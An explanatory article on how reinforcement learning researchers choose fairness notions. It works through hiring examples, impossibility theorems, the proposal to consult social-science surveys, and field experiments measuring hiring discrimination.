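# Choosing fairness notions for reinforcement learning from social-science surveys

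## Fairness notions, reinforcement learning and three kinds of survey

Algorithmic fairness is a field of computer science that studies how programs that make decisions about people can avoid discriminating against them. Its basic tool is the fairness notion, a mathematical condition that a decision system must meet to count as fair. Researchers have proposed many such conditions for hiring, lending, university admission, bail and health care. A system usually cannot meet them all at once, so somebody has to choose among them. In *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Gajane, Saxena and colleagues (2022) proposed that reinforcement learning researchers choose notions separately for each domain, meaning an area of life such as hiring or credit, and consult social-science surveys when they do. Understanding this proposal requires some machine learning vocabulary, familiarity with the main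 fairness notions, and care with the word "survey", which covers quite different kinds of research.

### Hiring as a learning problem

Most work on fairness concerns supervised learning, in which a program learns from past cases with known outcomes to predict the outcomes of new ones. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a number that rates the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total it receives. Gajane and colleagues use hiring as their running example, which fits because a firm sees applicants one after another, over months or years, and finds out only later how well it chose.

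Sutton and Barto (2018) define the usual terms in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, most of them in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. In the hiring case, the state is everything the system takes into account when it decides: the applicant's file, the number of posts still open, and perhaps how earlier hires have turned out. The action is to hire or to reject. The reward is a number that follows the action, say +1 for a hire who proves qualified, −1 for one who does not, and 0 for a rejection. The policy is the rule the system uses to pick an action in each state. It can involve chance, so π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s.

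The system's goal is to maximise the expected return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones usually counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, the reward for the decision after next is multiplied by 0.81, while at γ = 0 only the reward for the current applicant counts.

A Markov decision process consists of the states, actions and rewards, plus a function p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to the next state s′ and the reward r. The function depends only on s and a, so the state must include every fact about the past that still affects the next state or reward. If filling a post today leaves one fewer for tomorrow, the state must include the number of open posts. Because actions influence later states, a policy can look sensible for each applicant and still do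 badly over time. For instance, if a firm keeps turning down graduates of one college, they may stop applying.

A bandit, named after the slot machine, is a reinforcement learning problem with only one state. It has k actions, or "arms", each with its own unknown distribution of rewards, and pulling an arm doesn't affect the next round. In a contextual bandit, the system also sees some information before it chooses, such as the applicants' files, but its choice still has no influence on who applies next. Even in this simple setting, the system learns only about the people it picks, so it has to divide its choices between exploitation (picking from groups with a good record) and exploration (trying candidates it knows little about).

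That division can affect who gets a chance. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, treated the choice of whom to interview at a Fortune 500 firm as a contextual bandit and compared it with a supervised model on the firm's past applications. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4% of interviewees under the firm's own practice. Their share would have been 4.2% with the supervised model and 24.3% with the bandit. The paper estimates that the firm would have hired 32% of the applicants selected by the supervised model and 27% of those selected by the bandit, compared with 10% of those its recruiters selected. The bandit had no fairness notion built in. Between two applicants with the same predicted potential, it selected the one whose estimate was less certain, and such applicants more often came from groups with few members in the firm's records. The paper mostly measures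 quality by whether the firm would hire the person after an interview, so any bias in those hiring decisions would carry over into the measure.

### Four notions that compare groups

Suppose groups A and B have 100 applicants each, of whom 50 in A and 30 in B are qualified. These shares, 50% and 30%, are the base rates. The system hires 40 qualified and 10 unqualified people from A, and 24 qualified and 6 unqualified people from B. Whether these decisions are fair depends on which rates we compare.

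Write D = 1 for a decision to hire, G for the applicant's group, and Y = 1 for "qualified". Y is the label, the recorded outcome that stands in for the truth about a person. Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, means that each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The system hires 50% of A and 30% of B, so it violates demographic parity. The formula for demographic parity does not use the label, which Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017), in *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, count as an advantage in domains where reliable labels are hard to get. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a firm could satisfy demographic parity by picking qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other at the same rate. They add that when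 base rates differ, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor.

Their own proposals bring in the label. Equal opportunity means that qualified people receive the favourable decision at the same rate in each group:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

This holds in the example, since 40 of 50 and 24 of 30 are both 80%. Equalized odds keeps that condition and adds the same one for unqualified people:

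P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

The example fails here because the system hires 10 of the 50 unqualified applicants in A, or 20%, but only 6 of the 70 in B, or 8.6%. An unqualified applicant from A is more than twice as likely to be hired as one from B.

Predictive parity turns the condition around and starts from the decision. The share of favourable decisions that prove correct must be the same in each group:

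P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

In group A, 40 of the 50 hires are qualified, and in group B, 24 of the 30 are, so a manager who meets a new colleague from either group can expect an 80% chance that they are qualified.

| Rate | Group A | Group B | Notion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hires among all applicants | 50% | 30% | Demographic parity | fails |
| Hires among the qualified | 80% | 80% | Equal opportunity | holds |
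| Hires among the unqualified | 20% | 8.6% | Equalized odds (with the row above) | fails |
| Qualified people among hires | 80% | 80% | Predictive parity | holds |

When the firm's hiring system learns as a bandit, the firm can always count whom it hired, and in time it learns which hires were qualified, so it can check demographic parity and predictive parity. Equal opportunity also depends on how many qualified people the firm turned away, which it never observes. Liu, Radanovic and colleagues (2017) point out in *Calibrated Fairness in Bandits* that when each arm stands for a whole group, demographic parity means choosing every arm with equal probability. They find notions that condition on the true outcome harder to interpret in that setting.

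### Why no system can have them all

The hiring system above is not badly designed. Its failures follow from arithmetic, which became widely known through a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to receive a high-risk rating. The company behind the tool replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, which is predictive parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings belong together. In the data 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and with base rates that unequal, a tool with predictive parity must have unequal error rates. (A "positive" in that debate is a high-risk rating, so it is the unfavourable decision.)

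The proof rests on an identity that holds for any yes-or-no decision:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In hiring terms, p is the base rate, FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of unqualified people whom the system hires, PPV (the positive predictive value) is the share of hires who are qualified, and FNR (the false negative rate) is the share of qualified people whom it rejects. Group A's FPR is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%, and group B's is 0.43 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 8.6%. Only the first factor, which depends on the base rate, differs. If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and FNR, their FPRs cannot match, so equalized odds fails. The exception is a system that never hires an unqualified person, because both FPRs are then zero.

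If the system hired 14 unqualified people from B rather than 6, B's false positive rate would rise to 20% and equalized odds would hold. But only 24 of B's 38 hires would then be qualified, 63% against A's 80%, so predictive parity would fail. If the system instead cut A's hires to 24 qualified and 6 unqualified people, demographic parity would hold at 30%, but a qualified applicant from A would have a 48% chance of a job, compared with 80% for a qualified applicant from B.

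Demographic parity and equalized odds clash as well. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, show that a system can satisfy both only if the base rates are equal or if it decides at random. In their invented mortgage example, a third of experienced workers and a tenth of young workers repay on time. The bank preselects 30% of each group, and within each group it picks 30% of those who will repay and 30% of those who will not. This satisfies both notions, but it is no better than chance at picking people who will repay.

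Many systems produce a score and leave the decision to someone else. For these systems, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result about three conditions, which can all hold only if the two groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The first is calibration within groups, which means, for example, that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 in each group are qualified. The second is balance for the positive class, which means that qualified people have the same average score in both groups. The third, balance for the negative class, is the same condition for unqualified people.

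The hiring numbers show why. Under calibration, a group's average score equals its base rate. Let y be the average score of qualified people and x that of unqualified people. The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups, so group A gives 0.5y + 0.5x = 0.5 and group B gives 0.3y + 0.7x = 0.3. The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which means the system predicts perfectly who is qualified. Accepting approximate fairness helps little, since Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the three conditions can nearly hold only where base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem applies to human judges as much as to programs.

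Recruiters and lenders rarely work under either condition, so they have to decide which equality matters most in their domain, a choice no theorem can settle. The unequal base rates also need checking before anyone relies on them, because a base rate is only as accurate as the labels used to calculate it. If past assessors underrated people from B, that underrating explains some of the gap between 50% and 30%.

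### Notions that compare individuals

Another family of notions drops the group averages and compares one person, or one option, with another. Individual fairness means that similar people receive similar treatment. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave it this form:

distance(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

M(x) gives the probability of each decision the system could make about person x, and d(x, y) measures how different x and y are for the task. When the only decisions are to hire or to reject, the left side can be the difference between x's and y's chances of being hired. If d(x, y) is 0.1, those chances may differ by at most ten percentage points.

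Individual fairness is therefore only as good as d, the measure of similarity. Dwork and colleagues want d to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it. Gajane and Pechenizkiy observe that if d depends on race or gender, even indirectly, a system can satisfy the condition and still discriminate. Individual fairness implies demographic parity only when the two groups are very similar under d, so the forced choice now has to be made in choosing d. Liu and colleagues adapt individual fairness to bandits as "smooth fairness", which requires arms with similar reward distributions to have similar probabilities of selection.

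Meritocratic fairness, which Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, introduced for bandits, means that the system never favours a worse option over a better one. With fᵢ(xᵢ) for the expected reward of candidate i, given what the file contains, the condition is:

πₜ(i) > πₜ(j) only if fᵢ(xᵢ) > fⱼ(xⱼ)

The fairness condition must hold for every pair of candidates in every round t, with high probability. A firm that already knew everyone's quality could meet it without losing performance by always choosing the best candidate. A firm that is still learning takes longer to perform well, because it may not prefer anyone until it has good evidence that the person is better. Joseph and colleagues measured this delay in a bandit without context. Ordinary algorithms begin to do well after a number of rounds proportional to k, the number of arms, while any fair algorithm may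 need a number proportional to k³. With ten arms, that is 10 rounds versus 1,000, up to constants. They also note that the condition does not require equal outcomes for groups. If one population is less creditworthy on average, it may receive fewer loans.

Liu and colleagues thought this too weak, since a group that is better by a hair may win every time. Their calibrated fairness means that the system chooses each candidate with the probability that he or she is the best:

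πₜ(a) = P(a has the highest reward)

In their example, one group always yields a reward of 1, and the other yields 2 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The averages are 1 and 0.8, so meritocratic fairness allows the firm to pick the first group every time. Calibrated fairness requires the firm to pick the second group 40% of the time, because that is how often it has the better candidate. No system can achieve this exactly while it is still learning, so they measure the total shortfall over all rounds, which they call fairness regret.

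With slightly different numbers, the two notions contradict each other. If the second group yields 10 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, its average is now 2, twice that of the first group, so meritocratic fairness forbids favouring the first group. But the first group has the better candidate 80% of the time, so calibrated fairness requires choosing it that often.

Gajane and colleagues also criticise meritocratic fairness for failing to address past inequities or biased data, and for assuming that a person's true quality can be accurately inferred from his or her file. Calibrated fairness doesn't resolve either problem, because it also accepts the rewards as given. Researchers have since extended several of these notions to decisions with long-run consequences. Others use welfare functions, which *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Reuel and Ma, 2024) describes as combining the benefits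 of several people into one number for the system to maximise.

### Three meanings of "survey"

If mathematics leaves the choice of fairness notion open, evidence about the domain from social-science surveys might narrow it. Gajane and Pechenizkiy use the word "survey" in two senses. They describe their own article as a survey of fairness definitions, meaning a review of papers, but they also write of "credible surveys" that reveal structural barriers facing protected groups, meaning research on society.

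A literature survey on fairness reviews published arguments and findings about when each notion is suitable, so it can show which notion fits a situation whose features are already known. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) is a survey with this aim. Its decision diagram leads to a recommended notion based on whether trustworthy labels exist, whether base rates differ, how harmful a wrong decision is and whether a regulation applies. The survey covers only single decisions that do not affect later outcomes, so it excludes a hiring system that influences its own future applicants.

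Discrimination studies can measure whether, where and how strongly a group faces unequal treatment or unequal barriers in a domain. Many don't use a questionnaire. In a correspondence study, researchers send employers fictitious applications that are nearly identical except for the applicant's name, and count the replies. Li and colleagues cite a large one by Kline and colleagues (2022), which found evidence that recruiters discriminate against Black applicants across a range of firms and industries. Such findings bear directly on the label because they give a reason to doubt that a gap such as 50% against 30% reflects only differences between the applicants.

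Researchers can use an attitude survey to find out which decisions or divisions people consider fair, and so what a given public would accept. They could, for example, show respondents the table of hiring rates above and ask which row ought to be equal. The answers would be evidence of people's opinions, but not of whether group B really had only 30 qualified people.

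## The proposal to consult social-science surveys, and current practice in reinforcement learning

Gajane and colleagues make this proposal in a single paragraph, which covers the last of three gaps they found in the theory of fair reinforcement learning. They claim that the social sciences offer a "vast amount of surveys" on which fairness notions apply in which domains, and that most researchers make no explicit use of them. They argue that these surveys could help researchers choose the most suitable notion for a domain and then justify an algorithm that uses it. If a regulator asked a bank why its lending system equalises approval rates rather than error rates, for example, the bank could point to findings about lending.

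The article later explains why fairness notions should be chosen separately for each domain. Discrimination varies by place and domain, and even between questions within one domain. In the United States, women make up 57% of college students but 26% of full professors and 14% of the presidents of doctoral institutions. A study of college access would therefore find little disadvantage for women to correct, while a study of senior academic posts would find a lot. The article adds that the issue matters more in reinforcement learning than elsewhere, because a reinforcement learning system usually has no knowledgeable supervisor to correct biased decisions along the way.

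The two passages describe different kinds of survey, though. The original paragraph refers to surveys that assess fairness notions, which might conclude, for example, that equal opportunity suits hiring. The later explanation refers to surveys of discrimination in the domain based on protected attributes such as race and gender. Those might report that employers reply less often to applicants with certain names, and the reader would still have to choose a fairness notion. So it matters a good deal whether surveys that assess fairness notions are plentiful. As evidence that they are, Gajane and colleagues cite the 2017 article by Gajane and Pechenizkiy and the works in its bibliography.

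### Six notions and their theories of justice

Gajane and Pechenizkiy matched each fairness notion then in use with a similar idea from philosophy or the social sciences. Most of these ideas are theories of distributive justice, which concern how a society should divide benefits and burdens. They then collected criticisms of each theory and used them to judge where the matching notion is unsuitable.

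Three of their notions need a short introduction. Fairness through unawareness means that the system makes no explicit use of protected attributes. Counterfactual fairness means that the decision about a person would have been equally likely if he or she had belonged to another group:

P(D = 1 had G been A | file, G = A) = P(D = 1 had G been B | file, G = A)

Preferred treatment allows a separate decision rule for each group if every group does at least as well under its own rule as it would under another group's. Suppose a firm hires members of group A who score at least 60 on a test and members of group B who score at least 70. More members of B would get jobs under A's rule, so the firm violates preferred treatment.

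| Notion | Matching theory or idea | Where Gajane and Pechenizkiy doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Unawareness | "Blindness" to race or gender | Other data reveal the protected attribute, and credible surveys show structural barriers |
| Counterfactual fairness | David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals | Health care and courts, where people often judge past decisions with hindsight |
| Demographic parity | Collectivist egalitarianism | Legitimate differences explain the unequal outcomes |
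| Individual fairness | Individualist egalitarianism | Nobody has a reliable, non-discriminatory measure of similarity |
| Equal opportunity | John Rawls's equality of opportunity | Strong evidence shows that race or gender affects people's prospects |
| Preferred treatment | Envy-freeness | An efficient division without envy is hard to compute |

The verdict on unawareness has the most direct support. Gajane and Pechenizkiy cite research that documents discriminatory practices under race-blind rules in education, housing, credit and criminal justice. They also cite an economic analysis by Fryer, Loury and Yuret (2008), from which they conclude that race-blind policies are less efficient than race-conscious ones in the long run. As an example of a task where blindness can work, they cite a study by Goldin and Rouse (2000) of orchestras that held "blind" auditions. The difference makes sense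 because a screen hides the musician and the playing reveals little about gender, whereas a credit file may contain an address that reveals a good deal about race.

For demographic parity, they turn to affirmative action in India and the United States, which they regard as its largest application in practice. Critics usually object that such policies ignore merit and reduce efficiency. The merit objection assumes that employers and colleges would reward merit if left alone, but several studies of discrimination suggest otherwise. On efficiency, Holzer and Neumark (2000) reviewed the research and called the empirical case against affirmative action "weak at best", and Deshpande and Weisskopf (2016) found no evidence of a loss in the Indian Railways. This evidence is useful, but affirmative action differs from demographic parity because an employer can give a group some preference and still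 hire from it at a lower rate than from others. The studies show that a push towards equal rates can have little effect on efficiency, but they don't show how much efficiency would be lost, if any, by making the rates exactly equal.

The equal opportunity formula by Hardt and colleagues matches Rawls's idea only loosely, because Rawls wrote about people's life chances in a whole society, while the formula covers the decisions of a single system. Critics of Rawls, such as the philosopher Richard Arneson, argued that equality of opportunity cannot cope with stunted ambition or with selection by bigotry. This criticism also applies to the formula to some extent, because the formula considers only people labelled as qualified. In the hiring example, 30 of the 100 applicants from group B were qualified. If poor schools had kept another 20 from qualifying, equal opportunity would take no account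 of them. Evidence of barriers earlier in life is therefore a reason to think that equal opportunity requires too little of an employer or a college.

The argument against counterfactual fairness is weaker. Gajane and Pechenizkiy rely on psychological research into two errors people make when they think about what might have been. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a past event as more predictable than it was, and outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. But a program calculates counterfactuals from a causal model. The people who build the model may well be biased, yet experiments on human judgement don't show that the calculation goes wrong in the same way.

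The last two verdicts draw little on social science. The objection to individual fairness is practical, since it fails where there is no good measure of similarity. Preferred treatment is challenged by a computer science result showing that, even with simple preferences, it is very hard to determine whether an efficient, envy-free division exists.

Gajane and Pechenizkiy also recommend two theories that machine learning researchers had not yet considered. Under Ronald Dworkin's equality of resources, an inequality is fair only if it results from people's own choices. Under Amartya Sen's equality of capability, society should compensate people who are less able to turn the same opportunities into achievements. Gajane and Pechenizkiy consider both theories suitable for domains where unchosen circumstances hold people back, but concede that the amount of information required could make them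 hard to formalize exactly. In 2017, a researcher following this advice in the domains with the strongest evidence of discrimination would therefore have needed some notions that had no mathematical form.

### How plentiful the surveys are

The 2017 article has 48 references, of which 12 are computer science papers. Most of the others are works of political philosophy, measurements of discrimination, evaluations of affirmative action or studies in psychology. Only a few come close to rating a fairness notion, mainly the work on blind auditions and race-blind policy, which bears on unawareness, and the evaluations of affirmative action, which bear on demographic parity. None appears to compare two mathematical notions for the same domain. This is partly because nearly all the social-science works on the list predate 2016, when Hardt and colleagues published equal opportunity as a formula.

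Gajane and colleagues also refer the reader to their own discussion of group and individual fairness, but most of that discussion is again argument. They summarise the philosopher Will Fleisher (2021), who holds that individual fairness is circular as a definition of fairness, because somebody must first make a moral judgement about which features count as similar. They also object that group notions allow "fairness gerrymandering", in which a system meets a condition for women and for Black people separately but still treats Black women unfairly. These objections are serious, but they apply to hiring, credit and health care alike, so they are little help in choosing a notion for a particular domain.

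The claim of a "vast" literature is thus reasonable for research on discrimination but much too strong for research that rates fairness notions. Choosing a notion from evidence of discrimination takes further reasoning, which Gajane and Pechenizkiy supplied themselves when they favoured demographic parity for domains with unreliable labels. They cited well-documented discrimination in employment, housing, credit and criminal justice to show that these are such domains. A critic could accept every study they cited and still dispute the inference to demographic parity, for instance by arguing that the firm should collect better labels.

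### The reasons researchers give

Two years after the proposal, Reuel and Ma reviewed the field again and found that researchers still had no structured way to choose a definition of fairness, which led to "often arbitrary choices of fairness definitions, without sufficient justification". They offer two explanations. First, most papers deal with a single application, so a definition made for smart-home devices or network traffic may not fit anything else. Second, many definitions came from other fields, such as welfare economics and network engineering, which had not agreed on a general definition either. Reuel and Ma doubt that anyone ever will, since the best definition depends so much on context.

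This is a judgement based on wide reading, not on a count of how many papers justify their choice. They also suggest a rather different remedy from consulting surveys. They want researchers to compare the merits and drawbacks of the definitions, for example by testing how each affects the performance of trained systems. Such tests would show how much performance a system loses under a given notion, but a hospital or a bank would still need some other reason to prefer that notion.

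Papers from 2025 and 2026 show some of the reasons researchers now give. The papers below are a sample, not a count, so they cannot indicate how common each reason is.

Several papers rely on a measure's reputation. In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) develop a way to make a trained system fairer without retraining it. They use the generalized Gini welfare function, which ranks the parties from worst off to best off and gives the most weight to the worst off. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, for example, benefits of 2 and 8 have a welfare of 4, while benefits of 5 and 5 have a welfare of 5. Following earlier papers, they require a welfare function to be efficient, impartial and equitable. Many functions meet those conditions, and they adopt this one "as a canonical choice". *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective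 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same function and describes it as well established, renowned and simple.

Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, give a similar reason for another measure. They search for cases in which a trained team of agents shares its rewards unevenly, such as a chase in which two simulated predators pursue the prey and the third lags far behind. To measure evenness they use Jain's index:

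(x₁ + … + x_N)² / (N × (x₁² + … + x_N²))

The index is 1 when all N agents receive the same reward and 1/N when one agent receives everything. They chose it because it is a classical, widely used measure. The agents are simulated, so there is no protected group or history of discrimination to study.

Other papers choose a fairness notion for mathematical reasons. *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) takes α-fairness from computer networking, where engineers use it to divide bandwidth. At α = 0 the system maximises the total benefit, and as α grows it gives more weight to whoever has least. Xu and colleagues wanted a fair objective for which they could prove that a round of training never makes it worse, and they tested the method on two simulated social dilemmas. They also mention fairness constraints, which they consider easy to interpret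 but often too specific to one domain. The 2022 proposal, by contrast, aims for a fairness notion that fits the domain.

Sometimes "fairness" means something else. *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) deals with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training language models in which a reward model learns from people's preferences to score answers, and the language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. Ouyang and colleagues call a reward model unfair if it favours, for example, long answers or one category of question. They treat the scores as a resource to allocate, and borrow a measure from research on resource allocation because it has three convenient mathematical properties. A survey of discrimination would be of little relevance to most of their work, because they state that their use of the word differs from the usual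 concern with social bias, although they count gender bias as one case that the method could cover.

The proposal would be more relevant to Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), who study lending and hiring in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*. They address the missing labels of people a bank has turned away. They consider "three common formulations" of fairness: equal opportunity, and two that compare the groups' shares of qualified people and of correct decisions. They leave out demographic parity because a bank can measure it without labels. That is sensible for a paper about missing labels, but Gajane and Pechenizkiy had recommended demographic parity for credit and employment because of this same property. A lender who relied only on the 2026 paper would not find the notion that the earlier article considered useful for lending.

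In *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026), Lee, Padh and colleagues come closest to the proposal. They argue that the suitability of a fairness measure depends on its social and technical context, and they discuss British, American and European discrimination law. They also cite a study which found that people's acceptance of random procedures depends partly on how familiar the method of randomising is. That matters for a bank that explores, because it may lend to one applicant and refuse a similar one by chance. However, Lee and colleagues use this evidence to examine the risks of exploration, not to select a fairness notion. Their simulated lender has no fairness constraint, and they report its results on several standard measures side by side. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) is another partial exception, as its references include a nationally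 representative study of gender discrimination in hiring.

One could defend the common practice by saying that these papers are about methods. Siddique and colleagues note that their technique works with any welfare function that meets their three conditions and is concave, meaning roughly that it never prefers a more unequal split of the same total. The Gini function may then serve as a placeholder until a user picks something better. *LEMUR* (2026), on agents that learn from several teachers with different preferences, reports Gini welfare only as an extra diagnostic and leaves the choice of welfare function, which it calls a normative question, to future work. This defence is reasonable, but it depends on whether somebody later chooses a welfare function, and experiments with a single default measure give that person little to compare.

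### Why the surveys go unused

Much of the work on fairness in reinforcement learning involves no protected group. Gajane and colleagues distinguish societal fairness, which aims to reduce discrimination, from non-societal fairness, which concerns constraints on how a system allocates resources. Their review found only three applications with a societal aim, in hiring, vaccine allocation and face recognition. It found far more non-societal applications, including internet traffic, video streaming, radio networks and self-driving cars. Engineers dividing bandwidth between data flows have no discrimination study to consult. But some non-societal systems do serve people, such as drivers at a traffic light, and an attitude survey could still show whether the public would rather cut the average wait or the longest one.

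Researchers also favour notions about which they can prove theorems. Gajane and colleagues list 17 mathematical guarantees for fair algorithms. Seven are for individual fairness, only two are for group fairness, and 15 of the 17 concern bandits, the simplest setting. One can't infer anyone's motives from the list, but in some cases the mathematics clearly shaped the notion. Jabbari and colleagues (2017) extended meritocratic fairness from bandits to problems with many states. As Reuel and Ma explain, the strict version forbids the system to favour any action unless its long-term value is higher, and the time needed to learn under that rule can grow exponentially with the number of states. Jabbari and colleagues therefore weakened the rule to forbid only favouring actions that are substantially worse. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026)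 goes further and defines fairness measures by the conditions that one of its theorems needs. Ordinary α-fairness fails one of those conditions, so the paper uses a transformed version that satisfies it. Such adjustments are reasonable because a notion that no system can learn to satisfy protects nobody, but that reason is unrelated to what fairness means in hiring or health care.

Habit probably adds to this. Once a few papers have used a measure, later researchers have to use it too if they want to compare results, and reviewers usually accept a citation to earlier work in the field as justification for the choice.

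Finally, the social-science literature was written for readers outside reinforcement learning. Philosophers debate principles for a whole society, economists evaluate policies that governments have tried, and sociologists measure how employers or landlords behave. A sociologist who finds that employers reply less often to Black applicants has answered her question, and she has no particular reason to say which error rates a learning system should equalise.

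## Studies that measure discrimination in a domain

Official statistics can show that one group gets fewer jobs or homes than another, but they rarely show why. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, explain that employers see many things about an applicant that a labour force survey leaves out. Two workers who look alike to a researcher may therefore look different to an employer, and a gap in their outcomes could come from race or from those other differences.

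Some researchers have therefore run in-person audits, in which a Black and a white tester with matched backgrounds apply for the same job and the researchers compare how far each gets. These audits can follow an applicant through to a job offer. But no two testers are exactly alike, and testers know the purpose of the study, which may affect how they behave in front of an employer. Audits are also expensive, so samples are small and a few badly matched pairs can determine the result. A correspondence experiment avoids these problems because it uses only written applications.

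### How a correspondence experiment works

Bertrand and Mullainathan started with real résumés from job websites, removed the names, and changed the schools and past employers so that nobody could recognise the owner. They sorted the résumés into higher and lower quality. From Massachusetts birth records they picked first names that were far more common among Black or among white babies. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped the names that people didn't link to the intended race. For most job advertisements they sent four résumés, two of each quality. In each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a Black-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a white-sounding one, such as Emily Walsh. They counted the employers who phoned or emailed to offer an interview.

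In 2001 and 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with white-sounding names received a callback 9.65% of the time, and those with Black-sounding names 6.45%. White-sounding names therefore received 50% more callbacks, about the same increase as eight more years of work experience would bring. Names can also suggest social class, but they found little relation between a name's callback rate and the education of mothers who chose it.

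Because the names are assigned at random, the two groups of fictitious applicants are equally qualified on average, so their base rates are equal and the group notions of fairness don't conflict. An employer who ignored the names would, on average, satisfy demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity together. A callback gap is therefore evidence of unfairness under almost any notion. But because the notions agree in this setting, the gap can't show which one to prefer when real applicants have different base rates.

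One result bears on the choice of fairness notion. A better résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names, a rise that could be due to chance. The racial gap was 4.1 percentage points among the stronger applicants and 2.3 points among the weaker ones. If we treat the stronger applicants as "qualified", the gap was larger among the people whom equal opportunity is meant to protect. The match is only rough, since all the résumés suited the job and sorting them into stronger and weaker was partly subjective.

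### Variation between employers, jobs and domains

Later experiments have mostly confirmed the direction of the gap but not its size. Quillian and colleagues (2017) pooled 24 American field experiments from 1989 to 2015 in a meta-analysis. White applicants received 36% more callbacks than equally qualified Black applicants, according to *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026), and the gap did not shrink over the period. *Do black lives matter to employers?* describes an audit in Boston and Philadelphia that found nearly the same gap. Before the killing of George Floyd, 24.5% of white and 17.9% of Black applicants heard back, a ratio of 1.37.

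Kline, Rose and Walters found a much smaller gap in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They sent more than 83,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies, with up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points, about 9% of the Black reply rate. They suggest that very large employers may be less biased than others. But the gap varied widely between companies. The worst fifth accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost, and the researchers could identify 23 companies as discriminating with high confidence. Companies that handled replies centrally had much smaller gaps.

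The average is even less informative for gender. Park and Oh, in *Getting a Foot in the Door*, pooled 37 American audits with 243,202 applications and found no significant gender gap overall. Kline and colleagues found no average gap either, but some of the companies they studied favoured men and others favoured women. Apparel stores tended to favour women. An apparel chain that read only the meta-analysis might miss this and treat its past hiring decisions as a safe guide to who was qualified.

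Hiring discrimination also varies by type of job. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (Braun, Bushnell and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from 2016 and 2017 with 36,880 applications from fictitious new graduates to 9,220 job advertisements. In management jobs, a Black man had to send about seven applications to get as many callbacks as a white man got from five. The gap in callback rates between them was 5.1 percentage points in management and 1.7 points in office and administrative support. Braun and colleagues argue that gaps are larger where employers rely on subjective judgment than where they can check applicants against tests, certificates or other verifiable criteria.

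Braun and colleagues also tested this idea more directly by assigning credentials at random. In jobs with little room for judgment, programming and data skills narrowed the gap between white men and everyone else by 3.7 points, which was enough to close it. In jobs with a lot of room for judgment, the same skills made no difference to the gap. The amount of judgment in a job was not assigned at random, so something else about management may contribute to the pattern. Bertrand and Mullainathan had found no significant differences between occupations, but they had about an eighth as many applications and could easily have missed them. If Braun and colleagues are right, a firm should trust past test scores more than past impressions of "leadership", and a fairness notion that uses labels is safer in clerical hiring than in management.

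The finding also suggests that withholding information from decision-makers can be harmful. "Ban the box" policies stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box* summarises an experiment conducted in New Jersey and New York City before and after such policies took effect. The results supported the concern that the policies encourage racial discrimination, presumably because some employers use race to guess whether an applicant has a criminal record. Fairness through unawareness differs in that it removes race itself, but designers who also remove other sensitive fields could create the same problem.

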